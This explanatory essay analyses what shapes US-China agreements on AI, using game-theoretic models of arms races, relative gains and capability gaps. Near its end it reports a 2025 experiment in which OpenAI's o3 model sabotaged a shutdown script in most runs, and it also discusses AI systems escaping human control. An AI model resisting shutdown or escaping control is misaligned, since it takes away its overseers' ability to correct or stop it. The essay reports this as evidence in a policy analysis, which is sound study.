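# What shapes international agreements on AI: the balance of power, industry competition or shared danger

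## The three explanations and what counts as an agreement

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are commitments between governments about how they will develop, use or report on AI systems. Agreements between the United States and China matter most because the two countries lead the technology. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), AI became a topic at a meeting of the two presidents only in 2023, although China had been American researchers' largest foreign partner since 2017.

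Scholars and officials disagree about what decides the outcome of such talks. One explanation is power, with governments signing or refusing according to the capability gap, or how far one country's AI programme is ahead of the other's. Another is industry competition, in which governments shield their frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, from rules that would slow them down against rivals. The third is shared danger, a disaster that would hurt both countries whoever caused it.

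Suppose two governments are considering a cap on the computing power used to train any single AI model. One country is a year ahead in AI. Its companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres, and some of its scientists warn that the next models may escape human control. The governments may agree to the cap, sign a weaker agreement, or sign nothing. The outcome alone would not be enough to identify the cause. If they signed nothing, for example, the reason could be the one country's lead, its companies' debts, or that ministers doubted the scientists' warning.

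### Four kinds of agreement

What the governments sign also matters. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, measure a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Agreements on AI fall into four kinds, roughly from shallow to deep.

- A **statement of principle** commits a government to words. After meeting President Xi in November 2026, President Trump said that both men favoured at least minimal safeguards on AI, and that they had not discussed definitions, as the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.
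- A **channel for reporting incidents** obliges each side to pick up the telephone when something goes wrong, and so to disclose a little. The United States and China agreed on one in September 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.
- A **rule on use** forbids one application and leaves development free. A promise that a human being will always take the decision to fire a nuclear weapon is a rule of this kind.
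- A **verified limit on development** restrains how capable a system a country may build and gives the other side a means of checking.

The order is only rough, because a rule on use changes nothing if neither army meant to break it. Even a numerical limit can be shallow. Downs and his co-authors cite the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) between the United States and the Soviet Union, which cut the number of launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

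A cause strong enough to produce a statement of principle may be far too weak to produce a verified limit. Downs and colleagues show why with a model of two countries that each charge a 100 percent tariff and agree to cut it. Each would gain by cheating, and the only deterrent is that the other would go back to high tariffs for a while. A cut of 5 percent holds if the punishment lasts two periods. As the cut grows, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. At a cut of about 37 percent it has to last forever, and no deeper cut holds. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they chose, but the general point applies to AI. A government can sign a statement to please its voters or improve the mood of a summit because it has little to gain by breaking it, whereas a verified limit needs something that outweighs the gain from cheating.

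By the same argument, the good record of past treaties offers little reassurance. States mostly keep their agreements, and some lawyers and political scientists had concluded from this that enforcement hardly matters. Downs and his co-authors compare these states to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes than before because it plays easier pieces.

American officials have made a similar distinction. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in major military operations that use AI. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs had to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, the capability gap did not prevent a rule on use, though it might still prevent a limit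 on development.

### Realism and the two strands of liberalism

The explanations come from older schools of thought about international politics. Realism starts from the fact that no authority stands above states. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that because nobody can enforce international law, cooperating can benefit everyone if others do the same but may bring disaster if they do not. A careful government therefore looks first to its power and security, and many realists add that it also considers whether a rival would gain more from a deal than it would. Cooperation is still possible, and much of Jervis's article is about the conditions that make it more likely.

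Liberals accept that there is no world government but think that realists make too much of it. One strand studies institutions. If two states expect to deal with each other for decades, each can answer cooperation with cooperation and cheating with cheating, and the value of future deals gives both a reason to cooperate now. Oye (1985) stresses in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that this works only if states can tell cooperation from cheating. Institutions help them do so through regular meetings, common definitions and inspections.

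According to the other liberal strand, a government's aims abroad depend on which companies, voters and ministries have won the policy debate at home, and its negotiators have to bring back a deal that those groups will accept.

The power explanation of AI agreements is realist, and the industry explanation belongs to the domestic strand of liberalism. The shared danger explanation is harder to place because institutional liberals build on common interests, but realists also assume that states want to survive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from defensive realism, the view that states seek security above all, and argue for mutual restraint.

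### The security dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Three models recur in this literature. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways to Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The table below sets out the memorandum's reasoning.

| | Russia does not build | Russia builds |
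|---|---|---|
| **Britain does not build** | (the memorandum leaves this case out) | Russia gains an offensive advantage; Britain is much worse off |
| **Britain builds** | Britain gains a defensive advantage at considerable cost | The advantages cancel out; Britain has spent a good deal and is no better off |

The officer concluded that Britain should build. He described the British line as defensive and the Russian one as offensive, though both would have ended in the same place. He never considered the case in which neither side built. Jervis notes that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

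The prisoner's dilemma describes a harder conflict. In the next two tables, 4 is a country's best outcome and 1 is its worst, and country A's rank comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. If they play only once, trust doesn't help, because a government that was certain the other would hold back would still prefer to race. Playing repeatedly can make cooperation possible, since each side can punish cheating in the next round. But this doesn't work if a single defection can end the contest, as it would if the winner gained a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will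 on every rival.

In Rousseau's stag hunt, the hunters will catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets a smaller meal and spoils the hunt for the rest.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here mutual restraint is everyone's first choice, and a country races only because it fears that the other will. How much trust it needs depends on the payoffs. If we treat the ranks as amounts and let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If betrayal is worse, so that a country that holds back alone gets −5 instead of 1, the order of preferences stays the same but *p* must exceed seven eighths. This is why Jervis regards the harm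 of being exploited as the strongest force behind the security dilemma, and why he thinks inspection can help where both sides would cooperate if they expected the other to.

Writers on AI disagree about which table fits. Katzke and Futerman choose the stag hunt, also called the trust dilemma. They argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, would expose even the winner to war, loss of control and the end of liberal democracy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) arrives at the same order of preferences, but only after raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the ground that deterrence and cooperation would both lower the risks. Without that change, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classes capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption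 of safe practices as a stag hunt, so the answer may depend on what governments are negotiating about. An older work, *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argues that both games are usually inadequate models of the problem. The tables help to state an argument exactly, but they cannot establish what governments actually prefer.

### What each explanation predicts

To test the explanations, one has to ask what should happen when a single factor changes and the other two stay as they were.

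| What changes | If power decides | If company competition decides | If shared danger decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The capability gap** | The depth of possible deals changes | Little changes, unless the companies' profits are at stake | Little changes; even unequal powers can agree |
| **Competition among companies** | Little changes | As it sharpens, governments refuse limits that are costly to their companies and still sign cheap statements | Little changes |
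| **The danger that governments perceive** | The wording of agreements changes more than their depth | Little changes until companies or voters ask for rules | As it grows, governments accept deeper deals, including verified limits |

The top left cell does not give a direction because the power explanation has two versions. In the first, a leader may refuse any limit that lets its rival catch up, so parity, or rough equality, should make agreement easier. In the second, parity may be the worst time for an agreement, because a small amount of cheating could then decide the race.

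*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) supports the more pessimistic version. In its model, two states each choose between pausing, which is safe, and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The model varies the gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control of the technology. When the states are nearly equal and that harm is small, the only stable outcome is a race. When the harm is large enough, both pause. In between, the result is either a stag hunt, where both pausing and both racing are stable, or a lopsided case, where the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. The model therefore includes both power and danger, and it gives thresholds at which one outweighs the other. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life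 Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

Greater danger does not necessarily lead to a treaty, either. Jervis points out that if mutual defection becomes the worst outcome for both sides, the game turns into "Chicken", in which each tries to convince the other that it will not give way. The more reckless government can then use the other's fear of disaster as leverage.

The middle row assumes that competing companies oppose regulation. Chatham House, the London institute, says they have commercial reasons to resist verification, transparency requirements and limits on capability. But companies can want restraint too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms and finds that they always race when the risk of a common disaster is low, but don't race forever when it is high enough. On this account, the danger changes what companies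 want, so the industry explanation gives the right prediction only if one also knows how dangerous the companies think AI is.

### Why the explanations are hard to tell apart

The three factors rarely change one at a time. Companies largely created the capability gap between the United States and China, so a rule that slows the American labs also narrows the American lead. An official who opposes such a rule can cite either the harm to the companies or the loss of the national lead.

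*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes how Trump, in May 2026, postponed an executive order that would have set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models before their release. He said that America was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that. Politico attributed the postponement to opposition from David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser. Meanwhile Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, was arguing that AI rules would help China gain superiority. The President and the industry's lobby both gave the balance of power as their reason, so their words alone don't show whether the government was protecting America's lead or the industry.

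Danger gets mixed up with power in much the same way. Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so he saw the risk as a reason to stay ahead, while others see it as a reason for a treaty. What leaders believe about a technology may also differ from what it can do. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect, whether or not they are right. A rise in measured risk that no minister has noticed is therefore not evidence for or against the danger explanation.

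Better evidence comes from cases in which the motives conflict, such as American export controls on advanced chips. Their stated purpose is to protect the American advantage in AI, and they reduce American chipmakers' sales. Washington tightened them again in November 2026, as one would expect if power comes first. The tightening is harder to explain if the government simply does what industry wants, though less so if "industry" means the frontier labs, which lose nothing when a Chinese competitor cannot buy chips.

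## Why rivals fear unequal gains

American export controls on chips block a trade that would benefit both the United States and China, because Washington thinks China would gain more from the computing power than the United States would from the sales. A government that reasons this way cares about relative gains, meaning what it gets from a deal compared with what its rival gets. Realists think governments usually reason this way about dangerous rivals, and that many mutually beneficial agreements fail as a result.

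### The realist argument

The argument that rivals fear unequal gains builds on Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Joseph Grieco used it against liberal theorists of international relations in a 1988 article, *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*. The argument has four steps.

1. No authority above states enforces their promises or comes to their rescue.
2. A state that is harmless today may be an enemy in ten years, and nobody can rule this out.
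3. States can turn what they gain from cooperation into military strength, so today's gain can become tomorrow's weapon.
4. A state therefore refuses a deal that helps its rival more, even if it would gain from the deal itself.

Few people dispute the first step. After the Cold War, Waltz wrote that nuclear weapons had changed how some states provide for their security but had left international politics a matter of self-help. A treaty on AI wouldn't change that, since inspectors can report a violation but can't force a nuclear power to stop. The third step depends much more on what the deal covers. Cheaper wheat makes a country a little richer and perhaps, after some years, a little stronger. But a country could put a more capable AI model to work on weapons or cyberattacks within weeks.

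Grieco calls states of this kind "defensive positionalists". Their basic goal is to "prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities" (quoted in Lieshout, *Neo-institutional realism*, 1992). They want to avoid falling behind and have no particular wish to get ahead. John Mearsheimer, whose theory is called offensive realism, thinks states seek as much power as they can get, because the strongest state is the safest. Grieco's state would accept an even split with its rival, while Mearsheimer's would do so only if it saw no chance of getting more.

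### Grieco's formula

Grieco wrote the idea down as an equation for what a deal is worth to a state:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is the state's sensitivity to the difference. If k is zero, the state cares only about its own gain. Grieco holds that k is always above zero, even between allies. It should be higher between old enemies, and higher when the gains are easy to turn into weapons.

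Suppose a deal gives the first state 3 and its rival 5. Its value to the first state is U = 3 − 2k, where k is the state's sensitivity to the difference in gains. U falls to zero when k is 1.5. If k is any higher, the state turns down a gain of 3 because its rival would get 5. If the rival hands over 1 as a side payment, both gain 4, and U is 4 whatever the value of k. Even a smaller payment helps a lot, because each unit transferred narrows the difference by two.

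| Sensitivity (k) | Gains of 3 and 5 | After a payment of 0.5 | After a payment of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 4 | −5 | −0.5 | 4 |

The rival has a reason to pay. If its own k is 2, the original deal is worth 5 + 2 × 2 = 9 to it and the equalised deal is worth only 4. But if the first state walked away, the rival would get nothing, so it is still better off with the equalised deal.

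A relative-gains problem is often about the terms of a deal, and bargaining can solve it. The difficulty is finding something to offer that will not strengthen the receiver more than the giver intends, as technology often does. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, give the example of Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. Some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. An American offer of advanced chips in return for Chinese restraint on AI would have the same problem, because the chips would add to the capability the deal was meant to limit.

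Lieshout accepts the realist starting point but finds two faults in Grieco's treatment. One is that Grieco's description of the theory doesn't match his equation. Grieco says that a state stays out of a deal if it expects its partner to gain more. But if the state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, the equation gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5. The result is positive, so the state signs even though its partner gains more than twice as much. Lieshout concludes that the equation fails to express what realists mean. The equation may still be the better statement of the theory, since real governments do accept some disadvantage.

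Lieshout's other, more serious objection is that Grieco measures gains from zero, as if a state that refuses a deal stays where it is. Refusing may leave it worse off. A state may hate that an ally will gain more from their alliance, but it will join if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. In the example above, a state with k at 2 values the deal at −1. It should refuse if it would otherwise stay at 0, but sign if it would otherwise fall to −10. For AI, this means we can't use the formula to predict whether a government will sign until we know what it expects from an unrestricted race.

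### A third state, and the cost of war

Two critics of Grieco built models in 1991 to find out when relative gains matter. Duncan Snidal concluded that they matter a good deal between two states but much less among several. Adding three more states to the example shows why. The first state still gains 3 and its partner 5, while the three outsiders gain nothing, so the first state's four rivals gain 1.25 on average. If the state compares itself with that average and k is 2, the deal is worth 3 + 2 × 1.75 = 6.5, compared with −1 when it had a single rival. Refusing also has a new drawback, because the partner can make the same deal with another state.

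That helps explain why medium-sized countries can sign AI agreements with each other without worrying much about who gains more. It explains less about the United States and China, because each government regards the other as its main rival. An American official worried about China's gains would take little comfort from gains over Brazil. Snidal himself allows that relative gains may still shape cooperation when a few states are much more important than the rest.

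Robert Powell objected to the equation itself. He argued that a state should care about its rival's gain when the rival could use it in a war worth fighting. In an invented example, two states, A and B, each hold territory worth 50, and each has an even chance of taking all the territory in a war. A proposed deal would give A a gain of 3. B would gain more and spend the difference on arms, raising its chance of winning to 55 percent.

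If a war costs each side 10, B can expect 45 from attacking and 50 from leaving A alone. B does not attack, so A can safely sign. If a war costs each side only 2, B can expect 53 from attacking. A would end up with 43, losing 7 instead of gaining 3, so it refuses the deal. In both cases A cares only about what it will own in the end, but it behaves as though k were zero when war costs a lot and high when war costs little.

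The blog essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) explains why Powell thought the debate had gone wrong. Economists assume that a firm wants profit whether it has a monopoly or a hundred competitors, and they explain its behaviour by its circumstances. Realists and liberals instead attributed different goals to states and argued about which were real, a question no observation could settle. Powell thought that a government's concern with relative gains itself needs explaining, and that it depends largely on how dangerous the government's surroundings are.

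In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), an exchange with his critics, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. He was less critical of Powell's model but said that it left out other important reasons for states to be sensitive to unequal gains. This objection is reasonable, since a government may worry that a stronger rival will bully it over trade or win away its allies, even when no war is expected. But Powell's result is more useful for AI because it narrows the vague question of how much governments mind unequal gains to whether a lead in AI would let the leader fight a war with few losses.

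### States that want only to be safe

Other critics are realists themselves. Jervis's article on the security dilemma, discussed above, already contains their main idea. If holding territory is easier than taking it, a state can defend itself against a rival that is somewhat stronger, and a small relative loss does it no harm.

Charles Glaser developed this into a case for cooperation in *Realists as Optimists* (1994–95). He starts from a state that wants only security, in a world where no one enforces agreements. Such a state risks being cheated if it cooperates, but competing is also risky, because it may lose the arms race, or win it and face a frightened neighbour that is now more willing to attack. Either risk can be the larger one, and when competing is riskier, a selfish and suspicious state should prefer arms control. Glaser adds that if states measure their gains in security, a rival's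 gain is usually welcome, because a rival that feels safe has less reason to start a war.

This weakens the fourth step of the realist argument, that states must refuse unequal deals, but not the first, that nobody enforces promises. The 2024 essay credits Glaser with trying to find a realist path to cooperation but criticises him for never saying what it would look like as an institution. The criticism is fair, but it concerns how states would cooperate and does not refute his argument about why they might want to.

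Colin Gray, a strategist who advised the Reagan administration, argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that states can agree on arms control only when they need it least. States that might go to war need it, but the hostility that makes war possible also stops them from agreeing to anything that matters. Friendly states could easily agree but have no reason to. A treaty between France and Britain on their nuclear arsenals, for instance, would not make anyone safer.

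Grieco's formula helps show what Gray has to assume. Hostility raises k, which makes agreement harder, but it also raises the value of avoiding a war, which both sides share. Suppose an arms treaty between enemies gives each an extra 6 by making war less likely. The gains of 3 and 5 become 9 and 11. The difference is still 2, so the first state now refuses only if k is above 4.5, up from 1.5 before. Gray's paradox holds if hostility raises k faster than it raises the value of peace. That may often be true, but he would need to show it case by case.

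Gray's claim is also hard to test. The United States and the Soviet Union signed nuclear treaties while they were enemies, but a defender of Gray can reply that any shallow treaty restrained nobody and any deep one came only after the hostility had faded. Unless we measure hostility separately from the treaties, no treaty could count as evidence against the claim.

### Would AI give its leader a decisive advantage?

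Most writers who fear a treaty on AI do so because they expect the winner of the race to gain a decisive advantage, not because of trade or prestige. If they are right, relative gains matter a great deal, since even a small lead at the wrong moment could let one side permanently subjugate the other.

Katzke and Futerman attribute the premise to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who compared the military effect of superintelligence to that of nuclear weapons. In their view, two conditions must hold.

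For one state to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals, AI capability has to jump very fast. If progress is gradual, other states can roughly keep up through their own projects, or see the danger coming and use threats or force to stop the leader. The new system must also overcome nuclear deterrence. China doesn't need to match the American military to be safe from it, because it can threaten to destroy American cities. An AI system would have to find and disable enough of China's missiles to remove that threat.

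The second condition restates Powell's question. As long as both countries can retaliate with nuclear weapons, war between them would be ruinous, and a lead in AI can bring money and influence but not conquest. If AI could disarm an enemy, the side that had it could fight a war with little damage to itself.

Nobody has shown that it could. The best evidence for a large military effect comes from cyber operations. Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. They conclude that one private company can now produce greater offensive cyber capability than states can. Even if that's right, breaking into browsers is very different from finding submarines or cutting off a military command that has prepared for sabotage. Katzke and Futerman also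 warn against extending the premise to weaker kinds of AI. If a system only matches human abilities, a country might gain more by spreading it through its economy than by building it first, as happened with earlier industrial technologies.

If Mueller is right that expectations are what count, the premise can lead a government to refuse a treaty or attack a data centre even if it is false.

### How Katzke and Futerman get to a stag hunt

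Katzke and Futerman accept the premise for the sake of argument, along with the assumption that states are rational, well informed and mainly interested in survival. They try to show that anyone who believes these things should want mutual restraint.

Katzke and Futerman begin with the risk of war. If superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, China has good reason to stop an American project before it succeeds, by cyberattack or even a limited strike. They consider three ways the United States might avoid such an attack, and think each fails.

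- China might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then China wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to.
- The project might stay secret. That is unlikely when it needs huge amounts of electricity, chips and staff. Even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- China might hold back because it expected to win. That implies a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

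Spying makes matters worse for the leader. The United States loses its lead if China can steal its AI model, but if China can't, China has a stronger reason to attack.

The next danger is loss of control. A system able to defeat the world's armies would be a mortal threat to its makers if it escaped them. A decisive advantage requires very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop methods of control, and a race would divert money and people from that work. Katzke and Futerman deliberately do not estimate how likely loss of control is.

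The last danger is that whoever controlled the system would have a decisive advantage over fellow citizens as well as foreign armies. An American victory could therefore end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

They conclude from these three dangers that the two countries face a stag hunt. In their payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. For the game to be a stag hunt, a country that races alone must get 2 and the one it leaves behind 0. (Their printed table shows the reverse if the row player's number comes first, as is usual.) With these numbers, a country does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. That is why they say verification could be far from perfect. Concern with relative gains would make a country want to race alone only if its k were above 4.

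The weak step is the one from "racing is dangerous" to "each country would rather hold back than win alone". Katzke and Futerman say that a "non-negligible" probability of disaster is enough. Whether it is depends on what victory is worth. Let *g* be the value of winning alone and *L* the cost of a disaster, both compared with mutual restraint, and let *r* be the chance that racing alone ends in disaster. Racing alone is then worth (1 − *r*)*g* − *rL*, and restraint is better only if

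*r* > *g* / (*g* + *L*)

If victory brings no extra gain, *g* is zero and any risk is a reason to hold back. If the gain from victory is a quarter of the loss from disaster, the risk must exceed 20 percent to justify holding back, and if the gain equals the loss, it must exceed 50 percent. A small risk is enough only because, in defensive realism, dominance has no value of its own.

Katzke and Futerman could reply that they took this assumption from their opponents, who say that America must race to protect itself. But some of the people they quote want more than protection. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 of democracies using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. That hope implies that he puts a high value on *g*.

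Even a state that wants only safety may value victory, because winning would permanently end the threat from its rival. Mutual restraint leaves the possibility of breakout, in which one party secretly or suddenly advances. If the chance of a successful breakout were 2 percent a year, the chance over twenty years would be about one in three.

Their own illustration shows that the confidence a government needs in its rival's restraint depends heavily on the numbers assumed. An American government puts the risk of losing control of superintelligence at 10 percent. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't, which it considers as disastrous as losing control, so it races. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China going ahead below 10 percent, which means being more than 90 percent sure of Chinese restraint. With the payoffs in their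 table, it would need to be only 11 percent sure.

The two figures differ so much because the table makes being left behind only slightly worse than a race, although Katzke and Futerman describe being at an enemy's mercy as a worst case. The table would give 90 percent if the payoff for being left behind were −71 instead of 0. The illustration leaves out the risks of war and of a seizure of power at home. If these brought the total danger of racing to 40 percent, the government would need to be only 60 percent sure of China. Katzke and Futerman's case therefore needs estimates of probabilities on which they take no position.

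The danger to democracy threatens citizens but not necessarily their leaders. A president who would control the AI system, or a ruling party that doesn't face elections it could lose, might see the concentration of power as a benefit. The two countries may then have different preferences, and a symmetrical stag hunt would describe only one of them.

### The fear of losing the American lead

McBride and Thierer (2025) oppose a treaty, arguing in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that binding limits on American AI would let other countries catch up or race ahead. They accept governments talking about safety but object to enforceable limits, because they expect authoritarian states to sign and then cheat, and because checking compliance would require more access to models, data and code than any government or company is likely to give.

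Dodge and Hochberg make the same case more bluntly. They say China favours arms control on AI because it is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware that runs them, so it would benefit if everyone else slowed down, and because it intends to cheat. American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, they argue, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it.

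The first of these reasons is purely about relative gains, and it would apply even if China kept every promise. If a cap lets the slower country catch up, China gains every month that America loses from its lead. Different terms could address this, since a treaty could set limits that preserved the gap, or China could offer something in exchange. Such terms wouldn't answer the argument about cheating, which applies no matter who is ahead. Addressing it would require verification or a reason for China not to want to cheat.

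Katzke and Futerman think the danger provides such a reason. Dodge and Hochberg point to China's record on trade agreements, as well as German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of arms treaties. The record is a good reason for caution, but it is weaker evidence about a case in which cheating might destroy the cheater, because subsidising an exporter doesn't put a country's survival at risk.

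Their alternative is for the United States and its allies to deny China chips, manufacturing equipment and cloud computing, and to develop AI as fast as possible. They admit that the current controls leak, and mention at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought access to restricted chips through foreign cloud services. The estimates they cite suggest that the West's control over these supplies could halve in five to ten years.

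They also never weigh the danger of losing control of AI against the value of the lead. They describe a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. From this they infer that controlling the spread of the most capable systems is extremely important, but a few pages later they recommend going as quickly as possible.

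McBride and Thierer are more consistent, because they think talk of existential danger is exaggerated. In the terms used above, they assume a high *g* and a low *r*. But they wrote in January 2025, when they could cite AI mainly as a help to cyber defence. The vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found make that view harder to defend, without simply favouring the other side. A model that can break into so much software is worth more to the country that has it, and does more damage if it is stolen or escapes control, so *g* and *L* both go up.

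Both articles also depend on America having a substantial lead to protect. McBride and Thierer called the United States the clear leader two days after Nvidia, the American chip designer, lost about $589 billion in market value. Investors were reacting to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that had reportedly cost less than $6 million to train. Dodge and Hochberg believe that DeepSeek almost certainly trained it on the output of Western models. But if Chinese companies can follow that closely by copying, the United States would give up less under a treaty than the treaty's opponents fear, because racing would not keep China far behind either.

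## How the size of the capability gap changes the chance of a deal

Opponents of an AI treaty fear that the United States would lose its lead under one. People who have modelled how the size of a lead affects the chance of a deal have reached different conclusions. Some suggest that rivals can agree only when they are roughly equal. Others suggest that an agreement needs a clear leader, who can slow down without falling behind. A third view is that a deal is possible only when the gap is moderate. Part of the disagreement arises because "gap" can mean at least four things.

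### Four kinds of gap

| Gap | What it compares | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Model performance** | How good each country's best models are, often in months: how long ago was the leader where the follower is now? | Outsiders can test only the models that companies let them use |
| **Computing power** | The chips, data centres and electricity available for research | A country with few chips can still copy ideas |
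| **Catch-up time** | How many months the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today | Nobody can observe it until the leader stops |
| **Perceived gap** | What each government believes about the other three | Governments can be badly wrong |

The same country can look close behind on one measure and far behind on another, so an official could cite a number to support either description. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind in performance but would need twelve months to catch a leader that stopped. Most of the follower's progress comes from copying, and its research amounts to what the leader could do with 1.7 percent of its own computing power.

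Gan's six-month lead is a judgement about a scenario, and he says his numbers are not estimates of what any country can do. He took the figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that in 2026 proposed a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about twelve. Where the lead falls in that range matters a great deal for policy. If the catch-up time is twelve months, a four-month lead implies that the follower gets 94 percent of its progress from copying, and an eight-month lead implies 58 percent. The leader should worry mainly about keeping its methods secret if its lead is four months, but the follower's supply of chips matters much more if the lead is eight.

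The gap between China and the United States is often estimated from test scores, by measuring how long the best open model, which anyone can download, takes to match the best closed one. This lag between open and closed models would equal the lag between the two countries only if every leading Chinese model were open, every leading American model were closed, and no company kept a better model to itself. The measured lag would shrink if an American company published a strong open model and grow if a Chinese company stopped publishing its models, even if China were no closer to the United States or further behind it.

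A negotiator most needs to know how fast China would advance if American progress stopped, and even a fair comparison of the two countries' best models would not show this. A company that trained its model on the output of a better one may match the better model's scores but still be unable to make the next advance on its own.

Governments also act on the gap they believe exists, even when they are wrong about it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The US Air Force thought that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief by boasting about his factories. American policy followed this supposed Soviet lead. In 1961 Washington learned that the Soviets had four missiles, when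 the United States had 40. By 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000.

### Would parity help?

Parity should make a deal more likely because two equal countries that accept the same limit give up the same amount, and neither has a lead to lose. Neither can be confident of winning, so both have reason to prefer an agreement that keeps them level. The objection that a cap on AI would let China catch up doesn't apply if China is already level.

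The difficulty is how equally capable rivals treat each other while they have no agreement. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a very simple model of this. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score, which is its skill minus its safety, builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70 percent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

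Suppose that both teams know each other's skill and that the leader is ahead by *D*. To win, the second team has to set its safety lower than the leader's by at least *D*. If the leader's safety is *s*, winning in this way is worth about *s* − *D* to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore stays out of the leader's way as long as

*s* ≤ *D*/*e*

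The leader keeps as much safety as its lead allows, which is none when the lead is zero. Between bitter enemies (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.3 means safety of 0.3 and a 70 percent chance of disaster, while a leader ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe.

Armstrong and his co-authors' model doesn't include agreements, but we can add one. Two equal and bitter enemies who race are certain to cause a disaster, so each gets 0. If both promised full safety, each would have an even chance of a safe victory, worth 0.5. But either could then cut its safety by one percent, win for certain, and get 0.99. Equal capability therefore gives both sides a strong reason to sign, but it also lets a tiny amount of cheating decide the race. Roussel and colleagues likewise found that near-equals race unless the harm from losing control is large.

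#### What rivals know about each other

The danger also depends on how much the teams know. Armstrong and his colleagues compare three cases: no team knows any team's skill, including its own; each team knows only its own skill; and every team's skill is public. The table applies their formulas to two teams. The second column gives the highest skill a team can have. When that maximum is large, differences in skill matter more, and a team gains less by cutting safety.

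| Enmity | Highest possible skill | Nobody knows: risk of disaster | Each knows its own | Everything is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

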